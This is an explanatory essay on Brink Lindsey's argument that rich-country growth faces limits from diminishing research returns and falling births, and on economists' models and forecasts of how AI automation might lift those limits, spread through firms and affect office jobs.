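# Brink Lindsey on AI, economic growth and radical abundance

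## Who Brink Lindsey is and why he thinks growth is slowing

Brink Lindsey is an American writer on politics and economics and a senior vice president at the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington. Since October 2022 he has published a series of essays called *The Permanent Problem*, about what rich societies should do with their wealth and whether they can keep getting richer. The essays appear on his Substack and on Niskanen's site. A podcast of the same name began in January 2024, and Oxford University Press published the book in January 2026. Lindsey thinks growth in rich countries is running into a natural limit and that artificial intelligence (AI) may be the way past it.

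Lindsey trained as a lawyer and spent seven or eight years representing foreign exporters in American trade cases before he took a pay cut to work on ideas. His official biography, the Niskanen Center's *Brink Lindsey*, says he worked at the Kauffman Foundation from 2010 to 2012 and was vice president for research at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. His 2007 book *The Age of Abundance* took a mostly cheerful view of what mass affluence had done to American politics and culture. In *From material abundance to mass flourishing, with Brink Lindsey* (2026), he tells his colleague Geoff Kabaservice that he once believed the worst of the upheaval had ended with the 1970s. His working title for the new project was "The Age of Abundance: What the Hell Happened?"

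Lindsey was worried about growth before he wrote the essays. His October 2013 Cato paper, "Why Growth Is Getting Harder", argued that growth needs more workers, better-educated workers, more investment and new technology, and that all four looked weak in the United States (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Why U.S. Economic Growth is Getting Harder*, 2013). *The Captured Economy* (2017), which he wrote with the political scientist Steven Teles, blamed slow growth and high inequality on elites who had rigged the rules. *Faster Growth, Fairer Growth* (Lindsey and Hammond, 2020) set out a policy programme in response, which included shrinking the financial sector because it hires would-be physicists to exploit small discrepancies in asset prices.

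### Keynes's forecast and the three crises

The phrase "the permanent problem" comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes. In 1930, with the Depression under way, he published "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", an essay about life a hundred years later. Keynes expected growth to resume and continue until most people no longer had to worry about food, shelter and clothing. Humanity would then have solved what he called the economic problem and would face its permanent problem of how to use its freedom from want "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He expected that people would have to unlearn the habits of countless generations, and he thought society might go through something like a nervous breakdown.

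The economist Michael Rushton, in *Reading Brink Lindsey's The Permanent Problem* (2026), credits Keynes with two correct predictions out of three. Wealth grew about as he forecast and the adjustment has been hard, but the working week did not fall to fifteen hours. Lindsey (2022), in *What is the permanent problem?*, judges the predictions similarly but dislikes Keynes's picture of the good life, which leaves out ambition, large projects and the work of raising a family.

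Lindsey thinks capitalism faces a "triple crisis" of inclusion, dynamism and politics. The crisis of inclusion is that the link between economic growth and the wellbeing and status of ordinary people is weakening. He thinks the educated top 20 or 30 percent live well and the rest are "on the outside looking in". The crisis of dynamism is that rich economies are becoming less able to keep innovating and growing. The crisis of politics is that democratic institutions have failed to address the other two crises, because the same class divide and media have damaged those institutions too.

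Lindsey thinks the economic problem is solved, but he still cares a great deal about growth. In *Links and some thoughts about early critics*, he quotes the book's claim that rich countries are "not yet rich enough to enable and sustain widespread human flourishing". The reason he gives in a 2026 interview on the Human Progress podcast is that most people keep their comforts only by working forty-hour weeks for most of their adult lives, many of them in jobs that are close to drudgery.

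### What has slowed, and what has not

American productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by an average of 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2005 and 1.3 percent a year afterwards, according to Peters (2024) in *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism*. After thirteen years at the slower rate, output per hour is about 12 percent lower than it would have been at the faster rate. Other countries have done worse. In *Is dynamism doomed?* (2023), Lindsey points out that British output per person rose by only 1.5 percent in total between 2007 and 2021, and that Italian output per person was slightly lower in 2021 than in 2000.

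Lindsey attributes part of the slowdown to causes unrelated to invention. In *The Age of Stasis* (2022), he describes two changes that raised American growth in the twentieth century but could happen only once. The share of women in the paid labour force rose from 19 percent in 1900 to 60 percent in 2000, and the share of young people finishing high school rose from about 6 percent in 1900 to 76 percent in 1970. Spending has also moved from manufacturing to services, where productivity is harder to raise. Lindsey cites an estimate by the economist Dietrich Vollrath that this shift accounts for about four fifths of the fall in productivity growth since 2000.

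That estimate makes the recent slowdown poor evidence that technological progress is running out, and Lindsey does not rely on the slowdown as evidence. He writes that he is unsure whether technological progress as a whole has slowed, but he calls it indisputable that progress *per scientist or engineer* is falling.

Lindsey names six causes of the crisis of dynamism. Four are cultural or institutional: the caution of people with much to lose, the hostility to large-scale technology that arose with the environmental movement, a turn away from solving physical problems, and the lack of a rival to capitalism. He treats these as drags on growth that might ease. The other two, diminishing returns to research and the worldwide fall in births, together look to him like a hard limit.

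### The arithmetic of research

His evidence on diminishing returns comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who split growth into two factors:

economic growth = number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity here means growth per researcher. The economists measured growth by total factor productivity, the part of rising output that extra labour and equipment do not explain. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing American investment in research, software and other intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated men, which gives the number that the money could have hired.

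Since the 1930s that number has risen 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. The two trends nearly cancel, which is why nobody notices them in the growth figures. For an economy that starts at 2 percent growth, they work out like this:

| Years elapsed | Researchers (start = 1) | Progress per researcher (start = 1) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
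| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1/2.8 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 5.6 | 1/7.7 | 1.5% |
| 73 | 23 | 1/41 | 1.1% |

Research effort has to double every 16 years, and growth still drifts down by nearly half over a lifetime.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in single industries. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's Law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in crop seeds has fallen by about 5 percent a year. It also fell at more than 85 percent of the companies in their sample.

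Lindsey is concerned with the column of researchers. The American population grew by little more than 1 percent a year over the period, so most of the increase in research effort came from moving a larger share of workers into research. That share cannot keep rising at 3.3 percent a year, because it would double every 21 years, and a country that started with one worker in a hundred doing research would have every worker doing it after about 140 years. Growth in research effort must slow to the pace of population growth long before then.

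### Falling births and the Empty Planet

Population growth is coming to an end. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, puts the world's average birth rate at about 5 children per woman in 1950 and a little above 2 today. Two thirds of people live in countries where the rate is below replacement, meaning too low to keep the population steady without immigration. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde estimates, in Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024), that the global rate fell below replacement in 2023.

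Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Bloom's co-authors, studied what a shrinking population would do to growth. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) begins with a simple model in which the growth of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population falls by 1 percent a year, each year's growth is 1 percent smaller than the last. Growth that starts at 1 percent falls to 0.99 percent, then 0.98 percent and so on. These gains have a finite sum, so incomes level off at about 2.7 times their present level while the population keeps falling towards zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

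He then adds the finding that ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each 1 percent added to the stock of knowledge makes research about 3 percent less productive. With this included, incomes level off only 60 to 90 percent above today's.

This is the grim case for Lindsey, who asks whether the path of progress ends in "a brick wall". In Jones's model, though, knowledge approaches its ceiling very gradually, taking between 85 and 133 years to get halfway.

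Jones's model also departs from Lindsey's argument in *Is dynamism doomed?* that once research hours per person stop rising, progress will shrink every year until it ceases, even if the population keeps growing. Lindsey writes that low fertility only brings the date forward. In Jones's model, if the population is constant, living standards rise without limit, though more and more slowly. If the population grows at 1 percent a year, growth in living standards settles at about a third of 1 percent a year. Living standards reach a ceiling only if the population shrinks. So under this model, diminishing returns alone would lead to slow growth, and Lindsey's argument for stagnation depends on the fall in births.

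### Ways of buying time

In *Technological progress vs. diminishing returns*, Lindsey (2023) first considers whether the population could start growing again. He thinks longer lives or artificial wombs might do this, but he does not want endless growth on one planet. The world's population quadrupled in the twentieth century, and two more centuries at that pace would bring it to 128 billion. Even that pace would not be enough, because research effort grew much faster than the population in the twentieth century.

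He then lists four stopgaps:

- More countries could work at the frontier of technology. He names China, India and above all Africa, where most future population growth will take place.
- The leading countries could admit more immigrants, provided they also bring them fully into economic and social life.
- A worldwide search for talent could find the "missing Einsteins" who never get the chance to do research.
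- Better-organised science could slow the fall in research productivity.

Lindsey says little about why these can only buy time, but the arithmetic supports his claim. The first three all add researchers from a finite pool, much as the entry of women into paid work once added workers. If together they doubled the world's research effort, that would equal 16 years of growth at the average US rate since the 1930s. Better organisation would affect research productivity instead. Even if it halved the rate at which that productivity declines, which would be a remarkable achievement, each researcher's contribution would still halve every 27 years, instead of every 14.

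### The objections he records

Lindsey tells readers to discount his conclusion by however much they doubt that diminishing returns are real, and he lists the grounds for doubt. (His passage credits the finding to a different paper, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, but the criticisms are of Bloom and colleagues.)

One objection is that research productivity may be falling in each established field while new fields keep opening up. Bloom and colleagues anticipated this. If new fields made up for the exhaustion of old ones, research productivity for the whole economy would hold steady, but they found that it fell by a factor of 41.

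The doubts about measurement are harder to dismiss. Of that 41-fold fall, a factor of 23 comes from the rise in research effort and less than a factor of 2 from the slowdown in growth, so the result depends almost entirely on the count of researchers. Lindsey mentions the possibility that government money has filled science with careerists, while the few who move it forward are as productive as ever. In that case the true number of researchers has grown much less than 23-fold, and most of the decline disappears. This is more plausible for universities than for chip makers, who pay for their own researchers and have little reason to hire 18 times as many as they need. In *Abundance and collapse, with Eli Dourado*, an episode of Lindsey's podcast, he and his guest also stress that most productivity growth happens outside the research laboratory, which makes a formula that credits all of it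 to researchers look too simple.

Research productivity may instead be falling because research is organised worse than it used to be, while ideas are as plentiful as ever. Lindsey replies that the cause doesn't matter for the growth outlook, because research productivity is falling either way. That forecast holds as long as nothing changes. But a badly run system can be fixed, and if bad organisation were the main cause, the limit would not be natural and the last of his stopgaps would be closer to a cure. The economist Brad DeLong made a broader criticism of this kind about the 2013 paper and similar work. In Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013), he argued that writers on stagnation were mistaking political failures in distributing income and managing demand for failures of innovation.

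Lindsey argues, partly from common sense, that research has diminishing returns. People make the obvious discoveries first, and returns diminish nearly everywhere else in economic life, so he thinks it would be strange if research were exempt. He also points to the historical record, in which research has increased hugely while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. He says he has changed his mind about many things and very much hopes he is wrong about this one.

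## How AI could lift the limit on growth, and why Lindsey doubts an explosion

The four stopgaps can only delay stagnation, so Lindsey then looks in the March 2023 essay for something that would remove the limit. He calls it a "technological miracle" and notes that many people think it is imminent. He means artificial general intelligence, AI that could do the full range of human mental work, or at least the continued rapid improvement of existing AI.

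Lindsey writes that machines have been taking over physical work for two centuries and computers have been taking over mental tasks for decades. Science and invention could be next. If machines could do those, the number of researchers would no longer depend on the number of people, and the world could "manufacture as many researchers as wanted". Factories and data centres might then keep research effort rising at its past pace, which population growth cannot do. Lindsey adds that if AI could also use robots to build machines, including copies of itself, production would need few people and productivity could soar.

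Lindsey doubts that a fully automated economy would bring a growth explosion, or singularity, in which output doubles in weeks. Some writers expect one, but he says the idea has always struck him as a "pipe dream". An economy that doubled every four weeks would be about 8,000 times larger after a year, whereas at 2 percent annual growth a single doubling takes 35 years. He admits that he may just lack imagination. He had his doubts before he had an argument for them, which he takes from a 2019 paper on automation.

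### Why one slow task holds back the rest

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of a process that began with the Industrial Revolution. Charles Jones, who derived the Empty Planet result, wrote the paper with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University. They build on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Food gets cheaper, people don't eat much more of it, and their spending moves to things that are still expensive to make. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

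The paper combines tasks with a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function. Suppose a research project consists of data analysis (D) and laboratory work (L), equally weighted. Its output Y is then

Y = (½D^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. When σ is below one, both tasks are essential, and no amount of analysis can replace laboratory work. Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links, because they limit the strength of the whole chain.

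The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/D + 1/L). Machines take over the analysis, and people continue the laboratory work at their old pace in every row but the last.

| Analysis done | Laboratory work done | Output | Analysis as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
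| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A tenfold gain in analysis raises output only 1.8 times, and an unlimited gain only doubles it, because analysis becomes so cheap that hardly any of the budget goes on it. In the last row, machines also do the laboratory work, so output rises as fast as productivity in the tasks, without limit.

Computers have behaved roughly like the analysis in this example. In a talk (*Chad Jones*, San Francisco Fed, 2025), Charles Jones points out that computers are now everywhere, yet their share of American income has fallen from about 3 percent to 2 percent over 25 years. Prices fell faster than use grew, as they would with an elasticity below one.

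Lindsey's statement that the automated share of the economy shrinks is slightly too simple. In the model, each automated industry shrinks as a share of the economy, but more industries keep being automated. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the total automated share rises and settles at about a third, and workers still earn two thirds of all income although they have almost no tasks left.

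### Growth without more people

Lindsey concludes that AI could "still liberate innovation from the population constraint" without causing an explosion if it automated most but not all research. In the model, this holds only if automation continues, a condition he does not mention.

If the analysts in the example move to the laboratory, the amount of laboratory work doubles. Combined with unlimited analysis, this raises output to four times its starting level. Automating half of all research tasks would then be worth as much as quadrupling the number of researchers, which took the United States about 32 years at its average pace. But this gain comes only once. Afterward, research effort can grow only as fast as the number of researchers, so Lindsey's limit applies again.

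Aghion and colleagues get lasting growth by assuming that machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year, so a fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. With the elasticity of 0.5 used above, and plenty of machines, automating a little over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year would raise effective research effort by 4.3 percent a year, matching the American record since the 1930s without adding researchers.

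In slides published by the Hoover Institution (2025), Charles Jones notes that the 2019 paper's steady-growth result for the production of goods holds only as automation approaches completion, so its relevance to modern economies is unclear. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) offers some historical support for the general idea. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87 percent of the growth in American total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving at their actual rate. Most of the benefit came from using machines for new tasks. They identified the newly automated tasks by querying ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic", so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

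Partial automation of research could even slow economic growth. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy in which machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second. If AI makes the first step very fast, new inventions displace old ones almost at once, nobody earns enough from an invention to pay for the human step, and growth tapers off. They offer this as a theoretical possibility, but it is awkward for Lindsey because it arises in the partly automated world he considers most plausible.

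### When no human task is left

The paper that Lindsey cites against the singularity also sets out how one could happen. If machines did every task in the production of goods, the growth rate would itself rise as technology improved. If they did every task in research, the equation for new ideas would be

new ideas per year = K × A^φ

where K is the stock of machines, A is the stock of existing ideas, and φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. When φ is positive, income in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

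Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find, which suggests that φ is negative. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might be a better fisherman than any human researcher, but that "it would not change what is in the pond". So the diminishing returns that make Lindsey fear stagnation are also a reason to doubt an explosion.

They may not be enough to prevent it. The equation above assumes that people still make the goods. If machines make the goods as well, extra output can be invested in more machines, which produce more goods and more ideas. Combining the paper's two cases creates a feedback loop strong enough to overcome even the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured.

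Full automation would remove the limit that human labour places on growth, but other bottlenecks would remain. Computing has become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much more they can improve. If tasks like power generation are essential, Aghion and colleagues argue, growth might stay low even with a superhuman AI.

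Lindsey's claim that an explosion needs *complete* automation also depends on the elasticity being below one. If it were exactly one, a tenfold gain in analysis would raise output 3.2 times, and an unlimited gain would raise it without limit. Aghion and colleagues show that an explosion could then occur while people still did many of the tasks. They think an elasticity below one is the natural assumption, partly because with a value above one, accumulating machines would cause explosive growth even without automation. Published estimates range from below one to above it.

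Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Charles Jones's framework assumes a fixed set of tasks and extrapolates from the slow automation of the past to a much more general technology. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti do allow for new ways of doing an old task, as when a satellite-guided tractor replaces an ox and plough. But in their model somebody or something must still till the soil. If AI could redesign production to make the hardest tasks unnecessary, the weak links would matter less than they calculate.

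### What economists forecast

Estimates of AI's effect on growth differ more than a hundredfold. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made one of the lowest, estimating that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He reasoned that most tasks exposed to AI were of low value or could not be reliably automated. Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year with an estimate of about 0.7 points, which they reached by making different empirical choices.

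Both estimates started from what AI could do at the time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the companies that build it, which it had not done a year earlier. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate for the AI of 2024.

Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects the gains to take decades. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth could well accelerate, but only after nearly all the weak links are removed. Conversable Economist, whose author edits the journal that published the essay, reports Jones's calculation that GDP (the economy's total output) would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, amounting to half of the economy's inputs.

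This figure depends heavily on the elasticity. If half of all inputs become unlimited and the other half stay the same, the formula above gives 19 percent with an elasticity of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor reports from Jones's work, and 100 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. A figure of roughly 50 percent over a decade has also circulated, for instance in *The Compounding Fail*, a Substack post about Jones's paper. The calculation leaves out whatever the displaced workers would do next and any discoveries the AI would make, so it illustrates weak links but is a poor guide to what Jones expects.

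His simulations with Christopher Tonetti include those discoveries. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. The numbers are preliminary, and the second case is deliberately extreme. But in slides for a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026) sums up the work as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" Although his work reinforced Lindsey's scepticism, Jones takes the explosion more seriously than Lindsey did in 2023.

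Most economists expect less. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists and skilled forecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent annual growth, somewhat above official projections. The survey also covered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and can shorten years of research to months or days. The 69 economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast for 2050 was only 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7 percent. The AI experts' median was 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust,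 Many Expect*.

Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. Faster progress in AI will therefore not settle the argument by itself. Economists who think weak links strongly limit growth could see AI surpass people at most tasks while barely changing their growth forecasts.

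*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares three scenarios for how much AI could raise American GDP by 2030, without attaching probabilities to them. GDP ends up 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the highest scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

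Very little of this comes from AI speeding up research, which adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. The effect is small because physical tasks such as experiments slow research down and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Still, research is the route that matters most to Lindsey, and it is the slowest one in their model. The near-term gains come from AI doing ordinary office work.

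The case for explosive growth rests on that feedback. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find that the standard growth models consistently predict growth about ten times faster than today's once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent, provided that such AI is developed. The more recent *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives a reason to expect it sooner: AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, which could compress years of AI progress into months.

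However, rapid progress in AI does not by itself produce rapid growth in output. Aghion and colleagues considered an AI that improves itself without limit at cognitive tasks. As long as physical tasks are essential, its direct effect on output is modest. It causes an explosion only if it also finds ways to make physical work vastly more productive, which again depends on robots.

| Forecast | What it assumes about AI | Horizon | Result |
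|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Limited use of the AI of 2024 | Ten years | 0.07 points a year added to productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | The same, with wider use | Ten years | About 0.7 points a year added |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' median | Whatever each economist expects | 2030 and 2050 | 2.5% growth; output doubles in 28 years |
| The same economists, rapid scenario | Better than people at most tasks by 2030 | 2050 | 3.5% growth; doubles in 20 years |
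| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Automation continues as in the past | 2075 | 2.5% growth; doubles in 28 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, extreme case | All industries automate like computing | About 2060 | Infinite income |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Does almost half of today's cognitive work | 2030 | 15% growth; doubles in 5 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Can replace labour broadly | 2100 | About 50% odds of growth ten times faster |

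Lindsey gives no growth rate or date in the essay. He rules out output that doubles in weeks, which is far more extreme than most forecasts that economists call explosive. The usual threshold for explosive growth is 30 percent a year, at which output takes more than two and a half years to double. Even if he is right that doubling in weeks is a pipe dream, growth could still be faster than any country has ever sustained.

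Lindsey also needs much less from AI than the enthusiasts do. In his 2025 talk, Charles Jones described a pessimistic case in which AI is only the latest in a series of great inventions, each of which kept American growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have slowed. Lindsey expects stagnation without such an invention, so he would count another fifty years of 2 percent growth as a large part of the miracle.

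## How seriously Lindsey takes superhuman AI, and how fast he expects it to spread

Lindsey kept rapid progress in AI out of his book because he didn't want his argument to depend on it. Lindsey (2026), in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, says he thought of it as a "cheat code" because many of the changes he described would come much sooner if AI was advancing as fast as its biggest promoters said. When he recorded the episode on 7 April 2026, he thought progress was not slowing and that AI's achievements were already "transformational".

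The idea of a cheat code fits the book's crisis of dynamism better than its crisis of inclusion. If AI weakens demand for office workers, the crisis of inclusion gets worse sooner. But if AI can do research, it could end the crisis of dynamism. Lindsey (2026) allows for this in a March episode, *The future of innovation, with Andrew McAfee*, where he says he chose the word "crisis" because growth could go either way.

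Those two episodes are the best guide to his current views, though both guests have a stake in AI. McAfee is a research scientist at the MIT Sloan School of Management and co-founded an AI company. Jack Lindsey is Brink Lindsey's youngest son and leads a team at Anthropic that studies what happens inside its Claude models.

### What language models can discover

Lindsey is tentative about how capable AI will become. In March he described two camps. One expects superhuman AI within a year or two, meaning AI that does essentially all cognitive work at least as well as the best people. The other doubts that a system trained only on language can be very creative outside its training data.

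He leaned towards the doubters, though he called his own thinking on the subject "confessedly primitive". He thought large language models, the systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, might make important discoveries by connecting things people had written down but never put together. He suspected AI would need some model of the external world to make larger breakthroughs, such as working fusion reactors or cures for cancer.

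McAfee said he had no informed opinion but listened carefully to Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, prominent AI researchers who have founded companies to build such world models. They want AI to learn how physical things behave, for instance that a dropped object falls.

Jack Lindsey gave his father a reason to doubt this division a few weeks later. He said a system has to learn a surprisingly sophisticated model of the world to predict the next word well. His example was a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, his colleagues could see activity inside it that represented the word "rabbit", and the model then wrote the line to end with that word. The experiment is good evidence that language models plan ahead, but it shows little about whether they understand physics well enough to design a reactor.

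AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 are a harder test of Lindsey's hunch. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI-generated method that OpenAI published in October. It multiplies large numbers in slightly fewer steps than most specialists had believed possible, so a system that only repeated the consensus in its training data would not have found it.

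These results rule out the strong claim that AI trained mainly on text cannot make real breakthroughs. They are easier to reconcile with Lindsey's idea of hidden knowledge. In October, OpenAI's AI proved that an important theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined. The outside experts who accepted the proof complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). Some of the AI's success may therefore have come from completing work that people had started.

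Brink Lindsey's doubts about fusion and cancer have not been settled. A computer can check a proof without touching the physical world, but a reactor design or a drug has to pass physical tests. Jack Lindsey said in April that he found models superb at carrying out experiments but weak at deciding which one to run next, partly because it is harder to train a model on tasks without clear right answers. Mathematics and programming have clear right answers, which may be why AI mastered them first.

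Lindsey will not put a date on superhuman AI. His son Jack told him that he now expected faster change than he had when he started in the field. Jack thought radical change within one to three years was possible, but he was open to a slower pace because new technology is hard to adopt. Lindsey called this answer "reassuringly vague" and said that anyone who is "cocksure" about timelines is "full of it".

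### Why firms may be slow to change

Lindsey is more confident about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday work. He told McAfee that the most excited forecasts badly underestimate the friction. The companies that build AI do not know how other businesses can profit from it, so people in those businesses will have to find out by trial and error. Earlier technologies of this importance took decades to spread, but he expects AI to spread faster.

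His example is the electrification of factories about a century ago, which McAfee described in more detail. A steam engine in the basement used to power the whole factory. When electricity became cheaper, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor but changed nothing else, so they missed much of the benefit. The larger gains came when owners put a small motor on each machine. They could then arrange the machines to suit the work and, as Lindsey added, build on a single floor. Manufacturers argued about this for decades, and the firms that led their industries at the start were not the leaders at the end.

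A company that adds an AI assistant to its existing procedures makes the same mistake as the owner with the big motor. Lindsey thinks established firms will naturally do this because they are afraid to dismantle the way they work. McAfee teaches executives from such companies and finds them keenly interested in AI. He still expects the companies to adapt slowly, because they consult everyone, plan at length and dread expensive mistakes.

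Lindsey expects start-ups to work out the best uses of AI, since they have no existing operations to rebuild. McAfee's example is SpaceX, which entered an industry that had seemed closed to newcomers. It was founded in 2002 and was reusing orbital rockets within about 15 years.

Regulation can keep start-ups out. McAfee has learned not to warn bankers that four 23-year-olds with an AI coding tool will take their customers, because opening an American bank requires so many permissions that few entrepreneurs try. Lindsey sees this as part of a wider "vetocracy", in which so many people can block a project that large changes to the physical world become very difficult. He thinks Europe is worse. McAfee said that European companies founded from scratch in the past 50 years and now worth more than $10 billion have a combined value of about half a trillion dollars, against $35 trillion for their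 American counterparts.

Governments may be slower still. Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at Niskanen, described their problems with technology in *Recoding America*. In one of her stories, retold by McAfee, the Department of Veterans Affairs built a health insurance website that apparently worked only at its own headquarters, where computers had the right combination of outdated software. Officials fixed it only after a veteran showed a member of Congress that the page would not load. An agency like that will not get much from better AI until it changes how it works.

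The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with Lindsey about the pace. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) argued that people will have to rebuild almost every institution around AI and that "the human bottlenecks are slow". He said the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, and he expects strong AI to take less time than that but more than a year or two.

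In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject scenarios of a sudden take-off, though they expect AI to become far more advanced than it was when they wrote. Like them, Lindsey expects AI to spread slowly, but he leaves open how the technology itself will develop.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because AI can do some of the work of installing itself, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. McAfee mentioned colleagues who had used AI to write a thousand lines of working code in a language they did not know, and an Anthropic tool meant to help banks replace software written in COBOL, a language more than half a century old. Cowen knew of a policy institute that wanted to hire one person to do the work of a whole think tank with AI agents, which he thought was probably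 already possible. Such help should greatly shorten the technical part of diffusion, but it will do less about delays over licences, and it cannot make a cautious board of directors agree on a plan.

### The productivity bet

If AI is spreading through the economy, output per hour should be rising faster. McAfee told Lindsey about a public bet on this between two economists. Erik Brynjolfsson, McAfee's frequent co-author, bet Robert Gordon of Northwestern University that American productivity growth would exceed 1.8 percent a year. Gordon thinks people exaggerate the benefits of computers. McAfee gave the terms from memory and believed the bet ran until 2029.

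The benchmark is halfway between the average growth rates before and after 2005. Over ten years, annual growth of 1.8 percent would raise output per hour by about 20 percent, compared with 14 percent at the post-2005 rate.

Recent data favor Brynjolfsson. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That was at the low end of the range for the past two years, so growth has been above the benchmark for some time. McAfee expected Brynjolfsson to win. In March, Lindsey said only that growth might be starting to pick up.

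Gordon bases his case on the last rise in American productivity growth, which began in 1995 and faded after about 2004. Lindsey noted that no other country had even that one good decade from the internet. Two strong years could be the start of another temporary rise. They are also consistent with slow diffusion, since growth of 2.1 percent is slightly below the average for the second half of the twentieth century.

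Lindsey worries that the supply of new ideas will limit growth over many decades. Companies can raise output per hour for years by using existing AI to do the same office work with fewer people, so a win for Brynjolfsson would not show that AI had removed that limit.

### What happens to office workers

Lindsey told McAfee that existing AI would inevitably replace a lot of white-collar work, but he distinguished replacing work from eliminating jobs. He doubts there will be sudden mass layoffs. He finds it "entirely plausible" that office workers will go through what factory workers have over the past half century, with demand for their skills falling relative to demand for other skills and their pay hardly growing.

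McAfee explained why people may keep their jobs even when AI takes over some of their tasks. In about 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better than radiologists did. McAfee thinks Hinton was right about the machines, yet America now has more radiologists than it did then. A job is a bundle of tasks, and if AI does 40 percent of them, the service may become cheaper, customers may want more of it, and the remaining tasks may become more valuable. McAfee would not predict whether the same will happen with programmers.

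The most recent evidence on office jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) find that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown say companies are failing to hire white-collar workers rather than laying them off.

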